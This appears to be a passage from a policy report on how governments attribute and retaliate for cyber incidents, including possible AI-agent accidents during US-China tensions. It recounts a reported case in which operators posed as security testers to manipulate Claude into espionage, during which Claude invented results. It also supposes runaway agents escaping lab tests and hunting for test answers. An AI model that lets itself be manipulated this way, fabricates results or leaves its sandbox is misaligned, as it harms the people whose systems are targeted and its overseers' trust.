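In July 2017, seven months after the 2016 expulsions, Russia ordered the United States to cut its diplomatic missions to 455 staff, which Putin said meant losing 755 people. MPR News' *Putin says US will have to shed 755 from diplomatic staff* (2017) describes the order as a response to new sanctions that the Senate had just approved. Frolov (2017), in *Russia's Response to Sanctions Shows Restraint*, considers it a delayed answer to the expulsions. It was probably both. An accuser should therefore be slow to assume that a rival who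 hasn't retaliated yet won't do so later.

The exchange over the SolarWinds breach, which had reached American government networks, ended sooner. In January 2021 the United States called the operation "likely of Russian origin". On 15 April it blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service with "high confidence", expelled ten Russian officials, sanctioned six technology companies and barred American banks from buying newly issued Russian government bonds, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021). A few days earlier, President Joe Biden had told Putin that penalties were coming and proposed a summit.

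Russia expelled ten Americans the next day, banned eight current and former officials, and stopped American missions from hiring Russians. *Russian countersanctions against the US* (2021), by the Polish research institute OSW, judged this response relatively moderate and not a clear escalation. Russia threatened to force a cut in American staff from 450 to 300 if more sanctions followed. Two months later Biden and Putin met in Geneva and agreed to send their ambassadors back. The advance notice may have helped, but OSW also thought Moscow feared harsher retaliation and could do little to hurt the American economy.

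Governments often match expulsions one for one. In July 2026 Russia expelled two Italian diplomats after Italy had expelled two embassy staff, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Expels Italian Diplomats in Tit-for-Tat Move* (2026). Xinhua's *Austria expels 4 Russian diplomats* (2026) reports that Moscow promised in October to react to the Austrian expulsions. Neither case was about a cyberattack. An equal reply lets both governments stop there and claim that they stood firm, but the accuser can't use it, any more than a denial, to judge whether the accused state is guilty.

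### Albania's break with Iran

Albania went further in September 2022, when it broke off relations with Iran over the July attack on its online services and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave. No country had cut ties over a cyberattack before, according to USIP, an American peace institute. Prime Minister Edi Rama called the response "fully proportionate", according to DW's *Albania cuts ties with Iran amid cyberattack allegations* (2022). *Albania severs diplomatic ties with Iran over cyberattack* (2022) reports that American experts had spent weeks in Albania and agreed that Iran was responsible.

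Within days of the break, hackers struck the computer system used by Albania's border police. American agencies later concluded that Iran had probably ordered this second attack in retaliation for the accusation and the break.

Breaking relations also closes the embassies through which the two governments could most easily sort out a mistake. Restoring relations can take years, even when nobody disputes what caused the break. Saudi Arabia cut ties with Iran in January 2016, after protesters stormed its embassy in Tehran, and the two countries did not agree to restore them until March 2023.

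### The EU's sanctions list

The European Union has had a sanctions regime for cyberattacks since May 2019. It freezes the assets of the people and organisations on its list, bans the people from entering the EU, and forbids Europeans to give any of them money. Sanctioning a hacker under the regime does not legally attribute the attack to a state. All member governments must agree to add a name, which makes a hasty listing less likely, although they may all be relying on the same intelligence.

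According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the first sanctions came in July 2020. Some listings came about five years after the attacks. The EU acted in October 2020 over the 2015 hack of the German parliament, and in January 2025 over attacks on Estonia in 2020. In March 2026 it listed three companies and two people, including companies based in Iran and China.

The largest round of cyber sanctions so far came on 13 July 2026, when the EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations. It also publicly blamed the 16th Centre, a unit of Russia's FSB security service, for espionage and sabotage. EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, notes that Britain imposed cyber sanctions in parallel with the EU for the first time. The British list had 24 names, and Germany summoned Russia's ambassador, according to Associated Press' *EU and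 Britain target Russian intelligence officers over a major cyberspying campaign* (2026).

Britain accused the same FSB unit of a failed attack on Poland's power grid. British officials believed the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity in winter, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Even so, the publicly known response was sanctions and protests, not force. The pressure to do more would have been much greater if the power had gone off.

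Apparently no person or organisation came off the EU's cyber sanctions list between 2020 and May 2026. The rounds of listings on the Council's timeline from 2020 to March 2026 add up to 19 people and seven organisations, and Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027* gives the same totals for the list in May 2026. Listings lapse unless governments renew them each year, which should make mistakes easy to correct. Perhaps every listing was correct, but one would also expect no removals if governments renewed the list out of habit.

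The May review changed the stated reasons for listing four people and one organisation. The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions* (2026) reports that eight countries outside the EU, including Albania, follow the renewed sanctions. If the EU listed someone by mistake, those countries would have to correct the mistake too.

### Covert replies and bombs

Some responses never become public. In a December 2016 White House statement, Obama promised that the United States would take further action against Russia, "some of which will not be publicized". Officials used similar language in 2021. In December 2014, three days after the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony hack, much of the country lost internet access. The Christian Science Monitor's *Was North Korea behind the Sony hack?* reported that the cause was not immediately known. North Korea blamed the United States,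 which did not publicly take responsibility.

A covert reply is especially dangerous when the attribution is wrong, because outside experts can't object to a response they don't know about. If the government that retaliated later discovers the mistake, it can't apologise without admitting what it did.

Publicly acknowledged bombing in response to hacking is rare. On 4 May 2019 Israeli aircraft hit a building in Gaza that Israel said housed hackers from Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed the territory. Carlini's *Israeli attack against Hamas cyber headquarters in Gaza (2019)* records it as the first publicly announced use of physical force as an immediate response to a cyber operation during an armed conflict. The two sides were already fighting that weekend, with hundreds of rockets fired into Israel.

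The Strategist's *HamasCyberHQ.exe has been removed* (2019) gives good reasons to doubt that the hacking caused the strike. Israel had already blocked the hackers, apparently with ease, and never said they had worked from that building during the failed attack. The building may also have been on its target list already. Israel bombed more alleged Hamas cyber sites in May 2021, and RANE's *IDF Says It Struck Iran's Cyber Warfare Headquarters* (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 Israel struck what it called Iran's cyber warfare headquarters in Tehran. Both times Israel was already in open conflict with its target, so these cases are poor evidence that a government at peace would bomb a rival over a hack. However, a naval standoff like the one in the payment case is not quite peace either.

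### When there may have been no attack

The United States may have punished Cuba for attacks that never happened. From late 2016, American diplomats in Havana reported headaches, dizziness and hearing loss, often after hearing strange sounds, and officials began calling the incidents attacks. In September 2017 the United States withdrew more than half of its embassy staff, and on 3 October it expelled 15 Cuban diplomats. Later that month, Trump said he believed Cuba was responsible.

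In March 2023 most American intelligence agencies judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary had caused the symptoms, though some victims and officials still dispute this. The American government had little to retract, because its official reason for expelling the Cubans was that Cuba had failed to protect the diplomats. But for years many Cubans had to travel to a third country to apply for an American immigrant visa. The embassy in Havana resumed full immigrant visa services only in January 2023.

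Governments also make mistakes when they use force. In August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Officials claimed that the factory was linked to chemical weapons, relying heavily on one soil sample, and outside experts soon challenged the claim. In May 1999, with the factory still in ruins, the US government unfroze the owner's money instead of fighting his lawsuit, but it did not admit that the strike was a mistake.

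Governments usually penalize hacking slowly enough that investigators would first discover an accident like the one in the payment case. The United States sanctioned North Korea 39 days after the Sony hack became public, and Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran 54 days after the attack on its services. The response to SolarWinds took 123 days, as long as outside researchers needed to trace the RubyGems attack to OpenAI. In the payment case, a government that took as long as any of these would learn the truth more than a month before it acted. But a government in a standoff may not wait that long, especially if it responds covertly.

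### Lifting a penalty

A government can lift a sanction by removing the target's name from a list, but someone has to persuade it to. In the United States, targets can petition the Treasury or sue, although judges usually defer to the government on national security. European courts have been stricter with governments. In 2013 an EU court annulled sanctions on Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank accused of supporting Iran's nuclear programme, because the Council of the EU had not proved its case. The Council appealed, and the bank remained under EU sanctions until 2016.

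American prosecutors can withdraw an indictment with a judge's permission. In 2015 they dropped charges against Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist in Philadelphia whom they had accused of sharing restricted technology with China, after other scientists explained that the prosecutors had misread the designs. Xi was in the country and could defend himself. Foreign intelligence officers seldom appear in an American court, so a mistaken charge against one could stay open indefinitely.

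Prosecutors may drop a case when the accused appears in court to contest it. Concord, a Russian company charged with funding interference in the 2016 US election, hired American lawyers to fight the case. In March 2020 prosecutors dropped the charges against it without saying that it was innocent, partly because they feared that a trial would expose sensitive information.

A government can make up for an expulsion by accepting new diplomats, but confiscated buildings are harder to get back. In June 2025, Russia was asking for the return of six properties seized between 2016 and 2018, according to The Moscow Times' *US Not Ready to Fully Restore Work of Embassies, Putin Adviser Says* (2025). TASS's *US refuses to discuss resumption of direct air service with Russia* reports that the Russian ambassador later complained that the State Department refused even to discuss them. Moscow was still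 raising the matter in August 2026, according to Sputnik's *Russia Raising Issue of Diplomatic Property in Its Dialogue With US* (2026). After so long, returning the buildings would be a concession to Russia, whatever the reason for taking them. A property seized because of mistaken blame could also become a bargaining chip.

### Has anyone taken back an accusation?

No government is publicly known to have formally withdrawn a considered attribution of a cyber operation to another state. South Korea came closest in 2013, after malware wiped computers at its banks and broadcasters on 20 March. The next day the country's communications regulator announced that it had traced the attack to an internet address in China. A day later the regulator admitted that the address belonged to one of the banks' internal networks and happened to match one registered in China.

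That correction was fairly easy to make because officials had not accused the Chinese government, and many already suspected that North Korean hackers were working through China. The regulator could also settle the question with a simple technical fact, and nobody had yet imposed a penalty. In April, South Korea officially blamed North Korea.

Governments find it much harder to retract an accusation they have made at a high level and defended for years. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying poison for attacks in Southeast Asia, partly because of yellow spots on leaves. Scientists later found that the spots they examined were mostly bee droppings. The United States has never formally withdrawn the accusation.

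Leaders who retract an accusation may lose their jobs or face demands for compensation, and allies who endorsed it will look foolish too. A more legitimate reason to hesitate is that guilty states will cite the mistake whenever the government accuses them, making some of its true accusations harder to believe. Proof of innocence is rarely as clear as a misread address, so officials can usually find a reason to keep believing their original accusation.

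In the payment case, the laboratory's logs would be unusually clear proof. If the government had only summoned the rival's ambassador, it could apologise on the fifth day and ask its allies to drop the matter. If it had expelled ten diplomats and the rival had expelled ten in return, it would also have to persuade the angry rival to reverse its own expulsions. If it had also secretly disabled the rival's port computers, it would have to decide whether to admit the attack.

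## How do American and Chinese accusations affect the next crisis?

Governments rarely retract accusations, so officials in Washington and Beijing would judge the next AI accident with a long list of old accusations in mind. Each government accuses the other of breaking into its infrastructure and preparing to sabotage it. The American charges have much more outside support, although neither government has published everything it claims to know.

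### American accusations

In February 2024 agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warned that a hacking group called Volt Typhoon was inside American communications, energy, transport and water networks. Some of the intrusions had lasted at least five years, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published by the American cybersecurity agency, CISA. The hackers kept collecting new passwords but showed little interest in other data, and at one site they reached a control system. The American agencies had "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt these services, and feared it would do so in a crisis or war. They described the intrusions in detail but did not explain how they knew that the Chinese state was behind them.

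Several security companies have observed the group's activity themselves. Fortune (2024) says that Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, reported on an overlapping group. The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* names Bitdefender, Secureworks and Microsoft among the others.

Chinese officials may have privately admitted to the Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on American critical infrastructure at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Their remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but the Americans understood them to mean that the attacks were a response to American support for Taiwan, according to SecurityWeek's summary of a Wall Street Journal story, *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. Most of the American delegation heard a tacit admission, according to a passage reproduced in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt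 Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025). China's foreign ministry dismissed the story as a "distortion of facts".

Salt Typhoon, a separate campaign, was mainly espionage. The hackers got into at least nine American telecoms companies and collected audio and data from senior figures, including Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks*. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) announced sanctions on a Sichuan security company and on a Shanghai hacker whom officials linked to a breach of the Treasury. In August, CISA (2025) and its foreign partners published a technical advisory on activity that overlapped with Salt Typhoon. SecurityWeek notes that the United States spies on its adversaries in similar ways.

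In November 2025 Anthropic, a private company, blamed a Chinese state group for a hacking campaign that used Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the hackers got into only a handful of their targets. Human operators chose the targets, approved the main steps, and persuaded Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences. Claude sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work.

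Anthropic did not publish its reasons for blaming China. It could see the accounts involved, so its reasons may have been good, but outsiders can't check them. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher, complained in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic's report also lacked the technical details other defenders would need to look for the same attack. *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, relies on Anthropic's announcement and takes the accusation at face value.

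In a September 2026 advisory, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The advisory is about copying models rather than breaking into systems. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests. Google and Microsoft had seen similar activity, according to Just Security.

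CyberScoop reports that the agencies also inferred from the scale of the copying that it was a critical part of China's industrial policy. That is a weaker claim, because six companies racing to catch up could all have copied American models without anyone in government telling them to. The Chinese embassy had called an earlier White House version of the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Reuters later reported that, in private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

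### Chinese accusations

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) says American agencies invented the Volt Typhoon threat. *Volt Typhoon III* (2024), the last of CVERC's three reports, calls the affair a "political farce". It alleges that the agencies wanted to protect Section 702, a law that lets them collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs added that American agencies and security companies wanted bigger budgets and contracts.

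CVERC's best evidence is the leaked source code of Marble, an American toolkit for disguising who wrote a program. A test example in the code includes text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian and Arabic. The leak supports the claim that American agencies have tools that could help them frame someone, but it does not connect those tools to the Volt Typhoon intrusions.

CVERC also cited Western research to argue that Volt Typhoon was really a criminal ransomware group. Trellix, one of the companies it cited, said CVERC had drawn "a false conclusion" from its work. Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024) found that two of the three companies cited had objected. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* found no new evidence in the third report.

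In April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged employees of the National Security Agency (NSA) on a wanted list for hacking the Asian Winter Games and local infrastructure that February. The police said the NSA had rented servers anonymously in Europe and Asia and had probably used hidden access points in Windows (Chen, Master and Lee, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*). Two American universities were also accused, without any explanation of their role. The police did not say how they got the three names, according to Fortune (2025), and the American embassy did not respond to Reuters.

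China's state security ministry published more evidence in October 2025, when it accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. Associated Press' *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) reports that the ministry counted 42 hacking tools. According to City News Service's *China Uncovers US Cyberattack Targeting 'Beijing Time' Center* (2025), the alleged aim was partly to prepare to "paralyze" the timing system. Banks, power grids and phone networks rely on accurate time, so the accusation is much like the one the United States makes about Volt Typhoon.

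CNCERT, China's computer emergency response team, published server addresses and a comparison of the newer tool's code with DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking tool. Hackers leaked DanderSpritz in 2017, and anyone could copy it after that, which weakens the resemblance as evidence. CNCERT dates parts of the newer tool to between 2016 and 2018. A part built in 2016 would predate the leak and support the Chinese account, but programmers can easily fake those dates.

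The NSA replied that it "does not confirm nor deny" allegations about its operations. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* reports that neither China's allies nor private companies had backed the charge. It adds that spying on a service with military uses would not necessarily breach the voluntary norms states have agreed at the United Nations.

The Chinese charges may still be true despite the lack of support. Schneier (2022), in *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation*, accepted a Chinese laboratory's account of NSA hacking against 287 targets in 45 countries. But the security researcher Lina Lau cautions that nobody has independently verified such Chinese reports, many of which she reviewed in inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025).

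Private companies also aren't neutral, because many sell to Western governments and some have customers in China. When Palo Alto Networks described a large hacking campaign in February 2026 without naming a country, it had to deny that Chinese procurement rules had influenced the decision, according to Claims Journal (2026). The Chinese embassy said accusers should rely on "sufficient evidence". That is a fair standard, but the Harbin police did not publish enough evidence to meet it.

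| Accusation | Outside support | Weakest point in public |
|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon (US) | Strong | How investigators linked the group to the Chinese state |
| Salt Typhoon (US) | Strong, mostly from allies | How closely the state directed the companies |
| Claude espionage (Anthropic) | Little independent evidence | No stated reason for blaming China |
| Distillation (US) | Good on the copying | Whether the government was behind it |
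| Volt Typhoon as a fabrication (China) | Very weak; cited companies objected | No link between Marble and the intrusions |
| Winter Games (China) | None known | No source for the names |
| Time centre (China) | None known, but the code analysis is public | Others could have copied the tool |

### Suspicion starts higher

A rival's record of real intrusions is a good reason to suspect it again. The United States keeps reporting new ones, most recently in August 2026, when NSA (2026) and the FBI warned of another China-linked group targeting military networks and infrastructure. American officers presumably found the false report in the Chinese ship episode easier to believe because they already expected the worst of China.

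In the earlier calculation for the payment case, the analyst started with a 60 per cent probability that the hostile state was responsible and ended at 76. Suppose the rival is China and the analyst, having just read about Volt Typhoon, starts at 80 per cent instead, with 15 for criminals and 5 for a runaway AI agent. The same evidence raises the state's probability to 89 per cent and the agent's to 9.

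But an analyst who uses the record to raise the starting probability should also use it to judge how a Chinese operation would look. Volt Typhoon hid for years, and in some cases may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. The intruder in the payment case worked around the clock and barely hid. If the analyst thinks a Chinese group would leave evidence like that only one time in ten, instead of one time in two, the probability that the state was responsible falls to 63 per cent and the probability that the agent was responsible rises to 31 per cent. This adjustment is less convincing during a naval standoff, because hackers who had been waiting for a crisis would no longer need to hide.

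The accusations also affect how officials interpret an AI agent they discover. After Anthropic's report, an American official might take such an agent as a sign of a Chinese operation. *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025) reports that Chinese police thought AI had probably assisted the attacks on the Winter Games. If a stray American AI agent entered a Chinese ministry's network, investigators there might therefore see the use of AI as confirmation that the NSA was responsible.

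Anthropic's case also weakens one of the best pieces of evidence for an accident, the agent's own written reasoning. The Chinese operators had told Claude that it was helping with a defensive test. An agent misled in this way could leave much the same notes about an authorised exercise as one that had really escaped from a laboratory's test. Investigators would also need the account records to find out who gave the agent its task.

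### Why a true denial doesn't help

China denies all involvement in overseas cyber espionage, according to Reuters, so its denial after an AI accident would leave the accuser's estimate of the probability that China was responsible at 76 per cent. If China privately admitted one in five of its operations, a private denial would lower that probability only to 72 per cent. China would have to admit more than two in three for the accuser to conclude from a denial that it was more likely innocent than guilty. The Geneva remarks were a small step towards such admissions, but someone described them to a newspaper, which gives Chinese officials a reason to say less next time.

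Washington has a similar problem. An explicit denial from the NSA would be unusual enough to be informative, but officials avoid giving one because people would then treat the agency's next "no comment" as a confession. So Beijing would give little weight to even a true American denial about a stray AI agent. The channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 would deliver the denial faster but wouldn't make it more credible.

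Western analysts have also come to distrust CVERC's technical reports because of how it has used other people's research. If China were falsely accused and CVERC published genuine logs to disprove the accusation, many of those analysts would probably assume that CVERC had selected or altered the logs. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), a group of American and Chinese authors, had already warned that disagreements over public attribution were damaging relations between the two countries.

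### When investigators find a real intruder

Power stations and water pumps break down regularly, including during crises. Engineers looking for the cause may now find Chinese hackers in the network. Chinese hackers really have broken into some of these networks, and American agencies have already said they are there to prepare for attacks on infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict.

Finding Chinese hackers in a failed utility's network is weak evidence that they caused the failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese hackers have access to one water utility in 20, and that 100 utilities have an ordinary breakdown during a month-long standoff over Taiwan. Investigators would find hackers at about five of them, even though the hackers caused none of the breakdowns. Those five cases would look like a coordinated attack, especially if nobody checked the working utilities for hackers.

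Investigators could check whether the intruder did anything shortly before the breakdown. This is hard with Volt Typhoon, which uses ordinary administrative tools and deletes some of the logs. An AI agent that breaks in with stolen passwords may also use ordinary tools, so if both had been active at a utility, investigators could easily blame Volt Typhoon for damage the agent caused.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much time a government needs to tell spying from the start of an attack, a question raised in an old Council on Foreign Relations blog post. A government that believes its rival is about to turn off the power may think it has to act before investigators finish. The Chinese government has accused the NSA of preparing to disable its official clocks, so if they failed during a confrontation, it would also have to decide whether to wait for investigators.

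Both governments have also had years of practice at responding to intrusions with restraint. The United States responded to Salt Typhoon, which reached a president-elect's communications, with sanctions and public warnings, and China responded to the alleged attack on the Winter Games with a wanted list. This experience may make officials slower to treat another intrusion as the start of a war, at least if it doesn't cause a blackout.

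### If everyone expects sabotage

Officials might suspect a rival even sooner if an AI project failed. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly everything, rival great powers would threaten to sabotage the project and might carry out the threat. The methods range from secretly spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a model, to physically destroying a data centre. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it could be stable if states managed it carefully.

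Training runs also fail because of bad code or faulty chips, and data centres catch fire by accident. If people already expected sabotage, a laboratory that lost months of work to a cooling fault would suspect a rival state, and its government might retaliate even though that state had done nothing.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as a clear red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals can reliably see how far each other's projects have progressed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that laboratories would need security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to get in. A laboratory with such security could not easily rule out an intruder after an accident.

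In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that states would spy on each other's projects and consider sabotage even if no one had written a theory about it. This is largely right, since American and Chinese officials were accusing each other of preparing sabotage well before the theory appeared in 2025.

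They also reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. That answers the objection about deterrence but not the problem of accidents. A government whose data centre has burned down still has to decide whether to retaliate, and it can't take a rival's silence as a sign of innocence if saboteurs don't need to identify themselves.

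The reply also fits badly with another part of their argument. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to start with mild sabotage and increase it gradually, so that each act warns the rival that it has crossed a line. A warning works only if the rival recognises it and knows who sent it. A state that has learned to look for such warnings could mistake a failed training run for one, and might respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is transparency. They propose that states agree on escalation steps in advance, talk continually about red lines and let others verify what happens in their data centres, for example through AI-assisted inspections. Inspectors who already knew a data centre could help show that a fire started in the wiring. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept such measures only gradually, under the pressure of mutual threats, so states would probably come to expect sabotage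 before they had the means to rule it out.

A runaway agent could cause trouble even sooner. Suppose an American laboratory's agent had strayed into DeepSeek's servers while looking for test answers and corrupted a training run, in the week after the distillation advisory. DeepSeek's engineers would have found damage caused by an American intruder, and they would have known that Americans had a recent grievance against their company. China's investigators would have been unlikely to consider that nobody in Washington had known about the intrusion.

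## Would leaders escalate on a mistaken attribution?

Most leaders would probably respond cautiously to a cyber incident, even if they wrongly blamed a rival. States have rarely answered hacking with force, and most people in surveys and war games avoid the most extreme responses. But most of this evidence comes from situations where nobody doubted who the attacker was, or where the damage was modest. It is weaker evidence of what a government would do if an AI accident stopped its pension payments during a naval standoff.

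### How sure a victim has to be

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a country that several others might attack. The defending country sees an imperfect signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, and decides whether to retaliate. It can detect an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker.

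Let *β* be the probability that a suspect is guilty, given the signal. Let *y* be the benefit of retaliating, as a fraction of the extra cost of hitting an innocent suspect. The defender retaliates when

*y* > 1 − *β*

The right-hand side is the probability that the suspect is innocent. In the payment case, the analyst who considered a runaway agent was 76 per cent sure that the rival state did it, so the government would retaliate only if *y* were above 0.24. The analyst who never thought of a runaway agent was 95 per cent sure, which lowers the threshold to 0.05. A government with a *y* of 0.15 would therefore hold back if it relied on the first analyst's estimate but retaliate if it relied on the second's.

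The defender's suspicion depends on each suspect's reputation as well as on the technical evidence. If one state attacks more often, the defender suspects it more after every incident and the others less. The others then have less to fear, so they attack more too. Baliga and colleagues see this pattern when Russia disguises its attacks as North Korean or Iranian. They also criticise the 2018 American strategy for concentrating on China and Russia, because that helps other attackers escape blame.

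Threats can't deter a runaway AI agent, so in this model it most resembles a false alarm. If AI accidents become common, each intrusion is weaker evidence of an attack, and victims should retaliate less often. That protects innocent states but also gives a state planning a real attack less to fear. Laboratories that quickly admitted their accidents would help to deter real attacks, because victims could be surer that the remaining incidents were deliberate.

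The model's defender knows how often each suspect attacks and how common false alarms are. No finance ministry has comparable information about AI accidents. The defender can still be wrong through bad luck, but never because it failed to consider the true explanation.

### When better detection backfires

Baliga and colleagues also worked out when better information deters attackers. The examples in the table are hypothetical and most are theirs.

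| Change for the defender | Effect on deterrence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It detects more attacks and always identifies the attacker | Helps | Iran finds a technical feature that only American attacks have |
| It misses attacks that it would have blamed on the wrong party | Helps | The US stops noticing independent hackers who look like Iraqi ones |
| It has fewer false alarms | Helps | A political party's security test no longer looks like a Russian attack |
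| It detects more attacks of every kind and identifies attackers as well as before | Helps | A ministry monitors more of its computers |
| It detects more attacks that are hard to pin on anyone | Can backfire | Iran detects more Israeli attacks, but some look Saudi |
| It becomes more certain about attacks it already punishes | Can backfire | The US finds a piece of code that only North Korea uses |

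In the Iranian example, Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but any attack that looks Saudi really is Saudi. Israel attacks at four out of five opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half of them. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. It is no longer sure enough to punish attacks that look Saudi, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes Iran less sure who is behind attacks that look Israeli too, and it stops retaliating altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia then attack at every opportunity.

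In the North Korean example, American analysts find a piece of code in only a quarter of North Korea's attacks. When they find it, they are certain who is responsible. When they don't, they are less sure than they used to be, and the United States retaliates a third of the time instead of two-thirds. North Korea responds by attacking at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

Both examples depend on attackers noticing the change and adjusting to it. If attackers behaved as before, extra information could only make retaliation more accurate. AI accidents are not deliberate, so better information about them has no such drawback unless it also changes how real attackers behave.

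Giving the defender a milder weapon can backfire too, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit may choose it over a harsher one that would deter attackers better. The milder weapon would do less damage to an innocent state, but the defender might use it on weaker evidence.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three authors, recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. This is sensible advice for a government that judges its own uncertainty accurately. But an official whose analyst reports 95 per cent certainty would think the origin was clear, even if the analyst was wrong.

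### The blame game

A government may also care about how it will look if it does nothing. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, modelled this as a game between an attacker and a victim. Some attackers are vulnerable to blame, meaning that an accusation or a counterattack would hurt them, and others are not. A victim who doesn't know which kind it faces should blame the attacker when

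*v* > (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*)

Here *v* is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, *g* is the victim's gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, *C* is its loss from blaming one that isn't, and *n* is its loss from doing nothing. With invented values of 6 for *g*, 10 for *C* and 2 for *n*, the victim should blame the attacker if *v* is above 50 per cent. If public anger raises *n* to 8, the threshold falls to 12.5 per cent, although the evidence hasn't changed. In the payment case, pensioners without money and a rival fleet offshore would both raise *n*.

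Edwards and colleagues consider when an accident or a third party could break a peace between two states. For that to happen, the victim must believe that the other state is responsible and find it worthwhile to blame that state. The accused state, which now sees itself as the victim, must then find it worthwhile to attack. Edwards and colleagues argue that Iran's silence after Stuxnet would have been rational if Iran thought that blaming the attackers would not hurt them.

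They also warn about unequal skill at attribution. A country that can't work out who is attacking it is likely to become a victim, so it may decide it has little to lose by striking first. Peace should be more stable if both countries improve their attribution, although Baliga and colleagues show why this isn't always true when there are several possible attackers.

### What people choose in surveys

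Both models assume that leaders calculate, but voters and officials may react in other ways. In 2019 Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published an experiment on how Americans react to different kinds of attack. According to *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023), participants were less likely to support retaliation for a cyber operation than for a physical attack with the same effects. Schneider (2018) had presented what appears to be the same experiment, with nine scenarios in which a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on an American power plant caused economic harm, deaths or nuclear fallout. The scenarios varied the weapon and the damage, so the experiment doesn't measure how people react to doubt about the culprit.

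The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes another experiment, with 800 people recruited online. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent chose offensive escalation. A minority of that size would not decide policy in most countries, but it could include a country's leaders.

In *Ladder Theory Part II*, Atherton describes an experiment by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave in which Americans generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, but wanted harsher responses as the harm increased. They were also more likely to support retaliation against a state or a terrorist organisation than against unaffiliated individuals. A government that wrongly blamed a state for a laboratory's accident would therefore probably increase public support for retaliation.

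Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, ran survey experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy. They tested deniable attacks, in which a state uses hackers or a proxy group so it can deny involvement. The cadets were more likely to prefer an escalatory response when the attack was deniable, but they preferred milder responses than they did for undeniable attacks.

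The two results are compatible because deniable attacks tend to be less intense. On an imaginary ten-step escalation ladder, the cadets might respond at step 4 to a deniable attack at step 2, and at step 8 to an open attack at step 8. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that states can risk going up a step or two near the bottom, while near the top every further step could be disastrous.

Deniability is different from uncertainty. Hardly anyone doubted that the soldiers without insignia who appeared in Ukraine in 2014 were Russian, but Russia could still deny sending them. If officials disbelieved a true denial after an AI accident and reacted like the cadets, they would choose a response harsher than the incident but still fairly mild.

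That is only partly reassuring, because the experiments cover only a single response. If the accused state also goes up two steps, the conflict moves from step 2 to step 6 in two rounds without either government doing anything it considers extreme. The cadets were also future officers answering a survey, with no allies to consult and no opponent who could retaliate.

### A war game about hacked nuclear controls

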